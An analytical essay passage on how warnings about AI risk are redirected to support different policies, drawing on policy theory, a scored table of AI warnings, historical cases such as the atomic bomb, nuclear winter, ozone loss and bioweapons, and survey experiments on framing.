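
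Officials rarely attend to one problem for long. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) explains that by the time they turn to a problem, it is too late to work out a new proposal, so successful advocates prepare a solution and wait for a suitable problem. An urgent warning should therefore help whoever already has a plan, even if another plan would suit the danger better. Senator Sanders, for example, was already drafting his ban on superintelligence before Coxon resigned.

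Cairney also distinguishes uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge, from ambiguity, which exists when people can reasonably understand a problem in more than one way. More evidence reduces uncertainty but may not reduce ambiguity. In June 2026, officials could have learned from better tests what Fable's jailbreak allowed, but they would still have had to decide whether to regard Fable mainly as a weapon that foreigners might get or as a tool that defenders might lose.

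Some people specialise in drawing attention to a problem without offering a solution. Political scientists call them "problem brokers" and think they can widen or narrow the uses others make of a problem, according to *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026). Dan Hendrycks acted as one when he kept remedies out of the extinction statement, and he lost much of his influence over what others would propose as a result.

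The economist Bruce Yandle explained how people with different motives come to support the same policy. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Yandle argued that regulation is especially durable when it has both kinds of supporter. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, he applied this to Altman's 2023 request for licences. Altman appealed to the survival of humanity, but a licensing system could also have let OpenAI help write the standards for later competitors.

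Yandle allowed that Altman might be sincere ("who can know?"), and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that such alliances need not be cynical. Yandle's theory fits speakers with a financial interest well, because the partner with money at stake has the most reason to work on the details of a law. But the theory explains a policy afterwards better than it predicts one, because somebody stands to profit from every option in AI. Nvidia stands to profit from open models, closed labs from licences, and military contractors from a race.

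### How "safety" changed its meaning

If a key word in an argument is ambiguous, people can use it to support a different policy without appearing to change the argument. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and AI safety organisations have done this with terms from safety engineering. The paper calls this practice "safety revisionism". Khlaaf and Myers West both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

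Engineers call a system safe if the harm it might do in a particular setting is below a level society has agreed to tolerate. They can express such levels as numbers. On one common scale, a protective system with the highest rating may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI researchers often use "safety" to mean that a model follows human intentions, or that its dangerous skills don't spread. A model could be safe in both these senses and still be too unreliable to help an army choose targets.

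Khlaaf and Myers West found the same change in two narrower terms. A safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The engineer must show that the system meets a standard someone else has already set. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead describes using a safety case to set the standard, so the company both chooses it and judges whether it has been met. In computer security, red-teaming means staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. In AI, it usually means trying to get harmful answers from a model so that its developers can improve the safeguards.

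Military officials who see these familiar terms may assume that a model has met the usual standards. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, developers have meanwhile used claims about existential risk and a race with China to push for fast military adoption. The Pentagon created Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate such models for defence, but the task force tested their general capabilities instead of using established safety methods. It ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid" experimentation.

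Competition with a dangerous rival does not by itself justify lower standards. A person also has to believe that the standards are not worth the delay they cause. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, is a good example. He developed formal risk analysis during America's arms race with the Soviet Union, and he held that in a democracy experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people.

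Khlaaf and Myers West cite Vice President Vance's Paris speech of February 2025 as a consequence of the changed meaning of "safety". Vance said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", then called for reliable power plants, which depend on safety engineering. They think the AI industry's use of the word made it easier to mock. In the same month, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of the testing institute Sunak had founded.

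The documents support the paper's claim that the terms changed meaning. The evidence that this change had effects is weaker. The paper identifies no system that an official approved after misunderstanding a term, and Vance might also have dismissed engineering standards if they slowed companies down. The paper also groups together people who disagree. Among the supporters of rapid adoption, it cites an article by Hendrycks and Schmidt, who recommended AI weapons but opposed a bid for AI dominance.

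The term "AI safety" is easy to redirect because engineers, extinction campaigners and critics of the industry all want to use it for different dangers. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* recounts that people worried about extinction first called themselves "AI safety" advocates, then abandoned the name after groups with lesser concerns adopted it. *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic* (2024) argues from the opposite side that companies could sell discriminatory policing or insurance software as "safe AI". A politician who promises "AI safety" therefore hasn't committed to addressing any particular danger.

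### Scoring the AI cases

The table scores eight warnings on their wording and on who issued them. Another reader might change some of the scores, especially those marked "partly".

| Warning | No remedy | Open actor | Danger as prize | Undirected urgency | Inevitability | Ambiguous words | Interested speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
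| Pause letter, 2023 | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| *Situational Awareness*, 2024 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic on Mythos, April 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Coxon's first post, September 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
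| Amodei's first pacing essay, September 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |

In every row of the table, the danger is also something people want to get first, so this feature can't explain why people redirected some of these warnings more than others. It may explain why people so often use warnings about AI to support a race but don't use warnings about natural pandemics that way, since nobody gains by having a pandemic first.

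The features "no remedy" and "undirected urgency" have identical scores, so these cases can't separate their effects. Neither feature was necessary for redirection. Anthropic's April announcement came with definite policies, yet others used it to defend open models, to propose a mutual pause with China, and to oppose a halt to data-centre construction. Stating a remedy mainly helps readers notice when someone has replaced it with a different one.

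Risk arguments were also redirected when the speaker had nothing to gain from them. Bostrom sold no AI models, and Coxon gave up a job at a company that sold them. Having something to gain did affect how critics responded. Karpf examined how each part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic, but nobody could object to Coxon on those grounds.

Whether an argument names the dangerous actor seems to be a better predictor of how easily it can be redirected. When an argument didn't name one, later users often filled in their own rival. Altman and Musk shared Bostrom's fear of whoever built superintelligence first, and worried about Google. In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated foreign nationals as the people to keep away from Anthropic's models. The pause letter was harder to use this way because it blamed a race among the labs, though Musk still signed it and started a new lab. Naming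 the actor doesn't always prevent redirection, however. Coxon blamed two American companies, and the head of one of them agreed with most of what he said and asked for tighter chip controls on China.

Five of the eight warnings contain ambiguous words. The extinction statement used "priority", which supporters of open release borrowed within months. The July letter used "pace", which the employees applied to a future option and Amodei to slower progress now. Anthropic used "security" in April mostly to mean repairing software before attackers arrived, while the government used it in June to mean controlling who could use the model.

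The claim that someone will build superintelligence whatever anyone does is less common in the warnings about AI than in the arguments people built on them. Bostrom did not make this claim, but Altman did when he proposed what became OpenAI, and Musk said something close to it when he launched xAI. It is better understood as a premise people add to connect a warning to the policy they favor than as a weakness in the warning's original wording.

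These patterns are suggestive at most. All eight warnings became famous, and the scorers already knew how people had later used them, which could have influenced the scores. A fair test would include warnings that nobody redirected and scorers who didn't know which those were. Part of that test could cover many texts, because *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* aims to sort posts by members of Congress into problems, solutions and neither.

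### Do interests decide the policy first?

A simpler explanation is that people choose policies that suit them and then cite whichever danger sounds most persuasive. If so, the wording of a warning hardly matters. Entman called the frame of a news report "the imprint of power" because it shows which interests competed to control the story.

Comparisons between countries give this explanation some support. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) found that the United States, the European Union and China all treat AI as a security matter, but each responds through its existing institutions. China's government, for example, regards threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and responds with broad, state-centred regulation.

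Companies also use the same danger to justify different requests. According to Abiri, AI companies' 2025 submissions on the White House's AI plan show how thoroughly the industry had adopted the language of national security. Amazon, which sells computing power around the world, wrote that national security was best served by "technological dynamism and open markets", whereas Anthropic cited national security in favour of export controls. Signé cites research that calls large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can publicise a problem, offer their own products as the solution and lobby for it.

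If interests come first, people should have held the same policy before the risk claim appeared, and many did. Zuckerberg was already citing competition with China in 2018, years before most politicians had heard of superintelligence. Beijing objected to exclusive technology blocs in 2023 and made much the same objection to Amodei's essay in 2026. Nvidia opposed tight chip controls before and after Mythos. Anthropic had wanted to keep advanced chips from China since at least 2024, before Mythos gave it another reason to do so.

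Others changed their policies. The Trump administration warned against excessive regulation in 2025, but asked developers to submit models for testing after Anthropic described what Mythos could do. Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 and asked for slower progress in 2026. Coxon lost his job because of his warning. Altman's record supports both explanations, since he first asked for regulation only a few months before he proposed building an AI company.

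Interests can also be compatible with more than one policy, as when OpenAI and Google signed the open-weights letter. David Sacks and Amodei differed over selling chips to China largely because they disagreed about how soon AI might become decisive, so their beliefs about the danger determined what each thought was in America's interest.

In Yandle's theory, bootleggers need the Baptists' arguments because legislators can't openly vote for a law to enrich bootleggers. Similarly, a company that wants licences needs someone credible to say that unlicensed AI is dangerous, and it loses that help if that person publicly objects to its version of the law.

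A company that has no use for a warning can also reject it. Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* describes companies and investors who play down AI's dangers while warning that regulation would give China the lead. One executive wanted no regulation until there was "some meaningful harm that is actually happening". But if every denial and every redirection counts as evidence that interests shape people's arguments, no behaviour could count against that theory. The dates when people adopted their policies are a better test, and the results are mixed.

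If someone has already settled on a policy, careful wording probably changes only how much of the author's authority they can claim for it. Nvidia would have opposed chip controls however Anthropic described Mythos. Wording could matter more to officials who have not yet chosen a policy, but even they may listen selectively. Signé cites a study by Schiff (2024), which found that public discussion of AI on social media drew Congress's attention when it was about the economy but not when it was about ethics. Legislators may therefore hear a warning about extinction mainly from people who have connected it to jobs, industry or competition, and those people will often have a policy to recommend.

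## Did danger claims about other technologies keep their direction?

All eight AI warnings were about something valuable as well as dangerous, so they can't show whether the value makes it easier to use a warning to support the opposite policy. Warnings about older technologies allow a rough test. After warnings about the atomic bomb and nuclear winter, governments built more weapons or defended existing plans. They agreed to bans after warnings about ozone loss and germ weapons, though the Soviet Union secretly broke the germ weapons ban.

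### The atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard helped write three warnings about the atomic bomb in six years. He drafted the first, a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in uranium was almost certain and that a bomb was conceivable, "though much less certain" (text in Carnegie Endowment, *Einstein's Nuclear Warning*, 2005). He asked for regular contact between the government and the physicists, attention to supplies of uranium ore, and money to speed up experiments.

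Einstein only hinted at why America should hurry. He reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official had a post at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. Roosevelt set up a committee and provided $6,000 for research. The full industrial effort began in December 1941.

Einstein's letter to Roosevelt recommended faster research and got it, so at first nobody used its warning to argue for a different policy. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the reason for haste, but the bomb project continued. Einstein later said that he would "have never lifted a finger" had he known the Germans would fail to build a bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Turn Back the Clock*.

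In June 1945 Szilard and six colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to change the policy. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that secrecy could protect America for only a few years, because foreign scientists knew the basic physics and Russia probably had uranium. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little over four years after the report. They also wrote that a larger stockpile would not make America safe, because a rival afraid of being outgunned would be tempted to strike first.

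The Franck Report therefore called for international control, and warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust this required. It suggested showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. But if international control was unlikely, it said, America should avoid even a demonstration, so that rivals would start late while America spent five or six years building a large stockpile. The same seven people thus used one danger to argue for both coordination and a form of racing, depending on how likely an agreement was.

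On 17 July 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues wrote in *A Petition to the President of the United States* that Germany's defeat had removed the danger of an atomic attack on America during the war. They argued that America's lead in atomic power brought an "obligation of restraint", and asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the surrender terms in detail and had refused them. Neither the president nor the secretary of war saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Szilard Petition*.

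After the war, the State Department asked five consultants how international control of atomic energy could work. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) concluded that inspectors alone could not enforce a ban. Atomic power and atomic bombs require much the same mines and plants, so a country with a power industry could switch to weapons, and its neighbours would always suspect that it might. By one estimate, guarding against diversion at a single uranium-separation plant would take 300 inspectors.

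The consultants proposed that an international authority control the bomb by controlling uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The authority would run the mines and dangerous plants itself. Any such plant in national hands would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge a country's intentions.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations that June. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) added punishments that no great power could veto. America would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union would therefore have given up its own route to a bomb while America still had some. It objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb and abstained in the December vote, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

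A fairer offer might have failed too. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* concludes from Soviet documents that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. The United States wanted the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe while its own army was shrinking. Both governments acted as though the bomb would protect them and that having more would protect them better, which Franck and colleagues had denied.

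The Danish physicist Niels Bohr drew a different conclusion from the same danger. In his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), he argued that only "full mutual openness" could create confidence and common security. He recalled in the letter that he had put his views to the British and American governments during the war. Oppenheimer later wrote, in a passage quoted by johnw, that Bohr wanted everything that might threaten the world's security to be open to the world in principle.

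Bohr's premise was that states have less to fear from rivals whose work they can see, which limits its use as an argument for publishing AI model weights. Someone who downloads an AI model has the working product, whereas someone who read a bomb design in 1950 still needed uranium and an enormous plant. Bohr's proposal also required the other side to open up, and the Soviet Union did so only decades later. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel writes that Soviet initiatives between 1986 and 1989, which exposed weapons programmes to foreign scrutiny, helped end the arms race.

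### Nuclear winter

The astronomer Carl Sagan believed he had found a danger that extra nuclear weapons could only make worse. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), he wrote that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and could freeze the continents for months. He estimated, very roughly, that 500 to 2,000 warheads could cause this, when America and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 long-range ones. A country that launched a massive first strike would suffer the cold even if its victim never fired back. Sagan therefore argued that weapons above the threshold made their owner less secure, and he recommended cutting the arsenals by more than 90 per cent.

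Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons welcomed the research. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* quotes their coordinator as saying that nobody could dismiss the research as activists' rhetoric.

Sagan also anticipated several ways others might use his claim, and argued against them. In March 1983, President Reagan had proposed a missile defence, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative. Sagan replied that even optimistic experts expected 5 to 30 per cent of attacking missiles to get through. Five per cent of 18,000 warheads is 900, which is within the range he thought could cause a catastrophe. He also expected calls for small, accurate warheads that burrow underground and start few fires. He granted that these would be safer for the climate, but thought rivals would see them as ideal for a first strike.

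Congress ordered the Pentagon to report on what the findings meant for nuclear policy. In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger (1985) accepted that severe effects were possible but thought nobody could yet predict their size, even roughly. He concluded that this possibility only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, and that the existing means of preventing it (deterrence, arms control and missile defence) "remain fundamentally sound".

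Weinberger strongly disagreed with people who argued that America could relax because fear of a nuclear winter would itself deter Moscow. He argued that America could not know whether Soviet leaders believed in the effect or how the belief would influence them in a crisis, and he saw no sign that they saw it as more than a chance for propaganda. He wanted to keep a strong arsenal and replace older weapons with more accurate, less powerful ones, and wrote that the possible effects on the climate made this more urgent. He opposed a freeze partly because it would stop these replacements.

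Weinberger argued that even a single layer of missile defence might protect the climate more than any cuts Moscow would accept soon. He and Sagan agreed that modest cuts would do little. The administration had proposed limiting each side to 5,000 ballistic missile warheads, a total of 10,000, which is five times the top of Sagan's range. Sagan concluded that the cuts had to be much deeper, while Weinberger favoured defences. Weinberger's conclusion further requires that Moscow would refuse deep cuts and that the defences would stop nearly everything. He didn't estimate how many warheads would get through, so he left Sagan's objection unanswered.

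The two men also disagreed about how to act under uncertainty. Sagan thought a prudent government would assume a threshold below the low end of his range. Weinberger wanted more research before changing targets or weapons. He cited a study of 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities, which found 30 to almost 300 times less smoke than comparable estimates by Sagan's team. This was a good reason to doubt the team's figures for wildfires, but Sagan considered burning cities the main danger. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider calculated a milder cooling, so Weinberger's general caution had some basis.

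Weinberger acknowledged that the Pentagon had adopted its policies before anyone began investigating nuclear winter. His report is therefore a clear example of an old policy being given a new justification. Government studies continued to take the danger seriously, so the report was not simply a denial. The National Security Archive (2022) describes a 1988 study that projected severe disruption of food supplies. The Archive also records that Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible".

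Others used Sagan's claim in ways that neither he nor Weinberger proposed. A 1984 opinion article in The Harvard Crimson argued that fear of crossing the threshold would prevent escalation, so NATO could credibly threaten to use small nuclear weapons on a European battlefield. The claim also raised doubts about existing plans to move people from cities to the countryside. The Los Angeles Times article *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* describes a study in which consultants warned that such moves might not help people survive for long.

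In this case, people disagreed about whether having more nuclear weapons protected a country. Sagan gave a physical reason why it didn't, but the Pentagon still thought a strong arsenal deterred attack. Sagan may have had more influence in Moscow. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power the same month Weinberger's report came out, said in 2000 that the research had been a great stimulus to act. Gorbachev also had economic and political reasons to end the arms race.

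### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a short paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Companies used these cheap, stable gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. Because almost nothing breaks CFCs down near the ground, Molina and Rowland reasoned, they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

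Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground, where it would cause skin cancer and damage crops. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs could stay in the air for 40 to 150 years, so the damage would continue long after emissions stopped.

Their paper explained the danger without setting out a policy, though Rowland soon called publicly for an end to CFCs in spray cans. If the listed features do invite redirection, the paper should have been easy to use in support of a different policy. One attempt came in May 1987, when newspapers reported that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel favored hats, sunglasses and sun cream over a treaty, though Hodel disputed the reports. The policy assumes that people can shield themselves more cheaply than companies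 can replace CFCs, and critics quickly pointed out that it would not protect fish or crops.

No state became safer or more powerful by emitting more CFCs. Manufacturers made money from them, and the British and French governments resisted deep cuts partly to protect their own producers. But a country's emissions damaged the ozone layer above every country, including itself, and gave its rivals no reason to emit more.

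Substitutes made it much easier to limit CFCs. America banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, after companies had found other propellants. DuPont, the largest producer, fought further regulation for years but backed international limits in 1986. It said it could develop other substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. DuPont could expect to profit from those substitutes, so it resembles the bootleggers in Yandle's theory, except that the policy that served its interest was also the one that followed most directly from the danger.

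In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve the production and use of CFCs by the end of the century. Researchers had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but governments acted before its cause was settled. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made it less profitable to leave the cuts to others. Later amendments replaced the cuts with a phase-out and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes, and China and India then joined.

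Governments could check compliance because CFCs came from a limited number of factories, whose output countries had to report, and because scientists could measure the gases in the air. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again after a crackdown there. Some manufacturers had gained by cheating, but the Chinese government could stop them without giving up any military advantage.

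### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, ordered the disposal of the American stockpile and limited research to defence. He warned that these weapons could have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics. The same warning could have justified a larger programme to deter others from using them, but two other beliefs led Nixon to give them up.

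First, America already had nuclear weapons to answer a germ attack, so its biological weapons added little. Second, biological weapons were cheap, and the more America learned about making them work, the more other countries could copy. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued to officials that America had an advantage in expensive weapons and would lose some of it by pioneering a cheap way to kill millions. American leaders therefore did not see having more biological weapons as protection.

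The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. Britain had proposed dealing with them separately from chemical weapons, which many armies still considered useful. A similar ban on chemical weapons took until 1993 and included inspections, which the 1972 convention lacks. A country that suspects cheating on the 1972 convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch had refused in 1946 to accept a veto that could protect violators.

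The Soviet Union signed the convention, then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed the Americans were hiding their work.

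American and Soviet leaders both knew these weapons were dangerous but disagreed about whether they were worth having. American leaders were persuaded to give them up without Soviet agreement because the United States hardly needed them. This made the renunciation easy but also limited what it could achieve. The convention established that no country could openly defend having these weapons, but it could not be used to expose a country that lied about them.

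### How far the cases support a rule

The table compares the cases on some of the conditions that might explain their outcomes.

| Danger | Policy the warning proposed | Did having more seem to protect its owner? | Substitute | Way to check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945–46 | International control | Yes, to both governments | None | Proposed but never tried | Arms race |
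| Nuclear winter | Cuts of over 90 per cent | No to Sagan, yes to the Pentagon | None that both sides accepted | Satellites, for large cuts | Pentagon kept its policy |
| Ozone loss | None in the 1974 paper | No | Other chemicals | Production figures and air samples | CFC phase-out |
| Biological weapons | Renunciation | No to America, yes to the Soviet Union | Nuclear deterrence | None | Ban, which the Soviet Union broke |

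Stating a remedy did not stop a danger claim from being used to support a different policy. Sagan gave numbers, named both countries whose weapons created the danger, and rebutted missile defence before the Pentagon recommended it. Molina and Rowland's paper on ozone, by contrast, set out no policy. Whether people believed the dangerous technology protected its owner fits the outcomes better, and also helps explain why the two superpowers treated the ban on germ weapons differently.

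But four cases are very few. A feature scored by coin toss would match all four outcomes, two redirected claims and two limits, one time in 16, and at least one of seven such features would match about 36 per cent of the time. The availability of substitutes also fits the outcomes, because spray cans had other propellants and America had nuclear deterrence, so these cases can't separate the effect of a substitute from that of a prize. Hindsight is also a problem, because all four cases are famous.

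Other cases don't fit this rule. Burning fossil fuels does not protect any state from climate damage, yet annual carbon dioxide emissions have risen a great deal since countries signed the climate convention in 1992. For much of that time there were no cheap substitutes. America and the Soviet Union also limited missile defences in 1972 and began cutting their nuclear arsenals in the late 1980s, though they valued both. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. States can evidently limit a weapon they value if each side gains more from the other's restraint than it loses from its own.

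The nuclear cases may also be a poor guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them point out that AI is fast-changing software that private companies develop, whereas governments controlled the early bomb. People also still disagree about the risks of AI, while nobody doubted what the bomb could do after Hiroshima. And because there has been only one nuclear age, nobody can test what would have happened if Moscow had received a fairer offer in 1946.

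Hatz argues the comparison is still useful, partly because the differences show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The consultants of 1946 had a physical material to control, uranium, and the nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips. Some researchers think tracking chips could make an AI agreement about as easy to verify as past nuclear ones. But chips would be harder for inspectors to detect because they are not radioactive, and controls on chips may come too late once someone has published a model's weights.

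The problem that made inspection inadequate in 1946 is worse for AI. Someone had to divert material from a power plant before they could make a bomb, but a business and an army can use the same AI model. If governments copied the consultants' solution, an international authority would have to run the data centres that train the most capable models. Companies and states would give up a major source of income as well as a possible weapon. They would find this easier if weaker or more specialised systems could provide most of the same benefits, as other chemicals did when they replaced CFCs, but people disagree about whether such systems can.

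AI also combines several of the older dangers. A system that escapes control would threaten the country that built it, like the smoke in Sagan's argument, and governments may doubt the prediction for the same reason, that nobody can test it safely. If the system stays under control, it could give a country a military advantage, like the bomb. Models that help people make viruses resemble biological weapons, because the skill is easy to copy once someone has developed it. Amodei hopes for limits there even with authoritarian governments, but a government can want to keep germ weapons from everyone else while secretly making its own, as the Soviet programme showed.

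## Does framing an AI risk change which policy people support?

Survey experiments can test how much the wording of a warning matters, which the historical cases can't show because nobody can rerun them with different words. Researchers randomly assign people different texts and ask everyone the same questions, so a large difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the texts. The results for AI are mixed, but they show that people's concern about a danger and their choice of policy can change separately.

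### The arms-race experiment

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, reported an early experiment on 2,000 American adults. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and three other groups each read one further message:

- The nationalist message reported that some military and technology leaders wanted much more investment to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo comparing China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
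- The war-risk message warned that both countries might rush to use military AI they could not understand or control, with catastrophic accidents. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message gave the same warning word for word, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation and also thought researchers could create it "for the good of the world".

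People then rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if America gave up some of its advantages. The table uses the weighted answers in the study's *Appendix B*.

| Message | Agreed with investing | Disagreed with investing | Agreed with cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
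| None | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% |
| War risk | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% |

Only the war-risk message had a statistically significant effect. Zhang and Dafoe reported that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, but that is the relative change in the average score, which fell by only about 0.17 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The published answers imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.30 points for that drop. The study also tested three messages on two policies, and if no message worked, at least one of the six comparisons would still look this strong about 9 per cent of the time.

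The null results are uncertain too, because with about 500 people in each group, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 points and would often have missed a smaller one. But a message written to promote racing clearly did not greatly increase support for it.

The war-risk and common-humanity messages come close to testing redirection because both contain the same description of the danger. That description lowered support for military investment when Musk's words followed it, but not when Hawking's did. However, neither man recommended either policy, and the groups differed by only about 0.16 points.

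Many people also saw no conflict between the policies. According to *Appendix C*, the correlation between people's answers about the two policies was only −0.05, and it strengthened to −0.12 among those who read the war-risk message. A warning can therefore increase support for cooperation without reducing support for a race. A survey can show which policy people would give up only if it makes them choose between the two.

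The experiment is also old. YouGov recruited the sample in 2018, before most people had used a chatbot. In addition, even the control group had just read about an arms race.

### Concern and policy

Critics of extinction warnings argue that the warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which still worried them more than catastrophe did.

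This is good evidence against one kind of competition between warnings, but it doesn't show which policy a worried person will support. Someone can fear both extinction and biased software and still want America to build AI first.

The same limit applies to a survey of people who attended a March 2026 event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the answers 89 people gave before and after it. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The share who wanted the risk to be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent. Newcomers changed their estimates most, with 60 per cent raising them and none lowering them, while no self-described expert raised theirs.

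The audience had chosen to come, and there was no control group. The survey also asked about "priority", which is as vague here as in the extinction statement. Someone who left the event more frightened might have supported either Sanders's ban or Aschenbrenner's long lead.

Making a danger seem closer may not change how worried people are or which policies they support. In a March 2024 experiment, Menon and Zhang gave groups of Americans different dates for the arrival of AI that could threaten their jobs. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who expected it soon were not significantly more alarmed than people who expected it much later, and they did not demand new policies.

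Policy preferences can also change without any increase in fear. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) studied 1,041 British adults of working age. Those assigned to use generative AI felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology better, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a preregistered experiment with 2,142 participants, found that positive messages about AI's environmental effects made Americans less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. So a frame can change views on AI policy, at least on a subject where few people have a settled opinion.

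Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue from message tests that warnings about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health problems mobilise people better than warnings about extinction. Several of them work for advocacy organisations, which is a reason for some caution. Even if they are right, a person worried about losing a job may want retraining or a tax on AI companies, neither of which would stop a race to superintelligence. Campaigners who emphasise these harms instead of extinction may therefore gain supporters who want a different policy.

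### When people hear both sides

Most of these experiments gave each person one message, but in politics people usually also hear a reply. In research published in 2004, the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked Americans whether an extremist group should be free to hold a rally. People leaned towards allowing it if they heard only about free speech, and against it if they heard only about the risk of violence. Those who heard both arguments mostly chose according to values they already held.

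In 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied how the strength of an argument changes the effect of framing. One experiment, about limiting a city's growth, used arguments that other people had already rated as strong or weak. Strong arguments changed opinions, but weak ones mostly didn't, even when people heard them twice. Two strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled out. When Chong and Druckman separated the messages by weeks in later work, many people sided with the most recent one.

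Suppose someone hears that superintelligence might escape human control, and then hears the reply that China will build it whatever America does. These findings suggest that the person will end up close to the position that fits their existing views of China and of government. The reply could change which policy they want without making them doubt the danger, and a survey that measured only concern would miss that change.

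The reply also builds on attitudes that are already common. Li's *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* surveyed people in both countries and found that each public trusted its own government most on AI and its rival's least. Timing may also help the reply, because a resignation or a frightening test result makes news for a week or two, while opponents of a bill can bring up China just before the vote.

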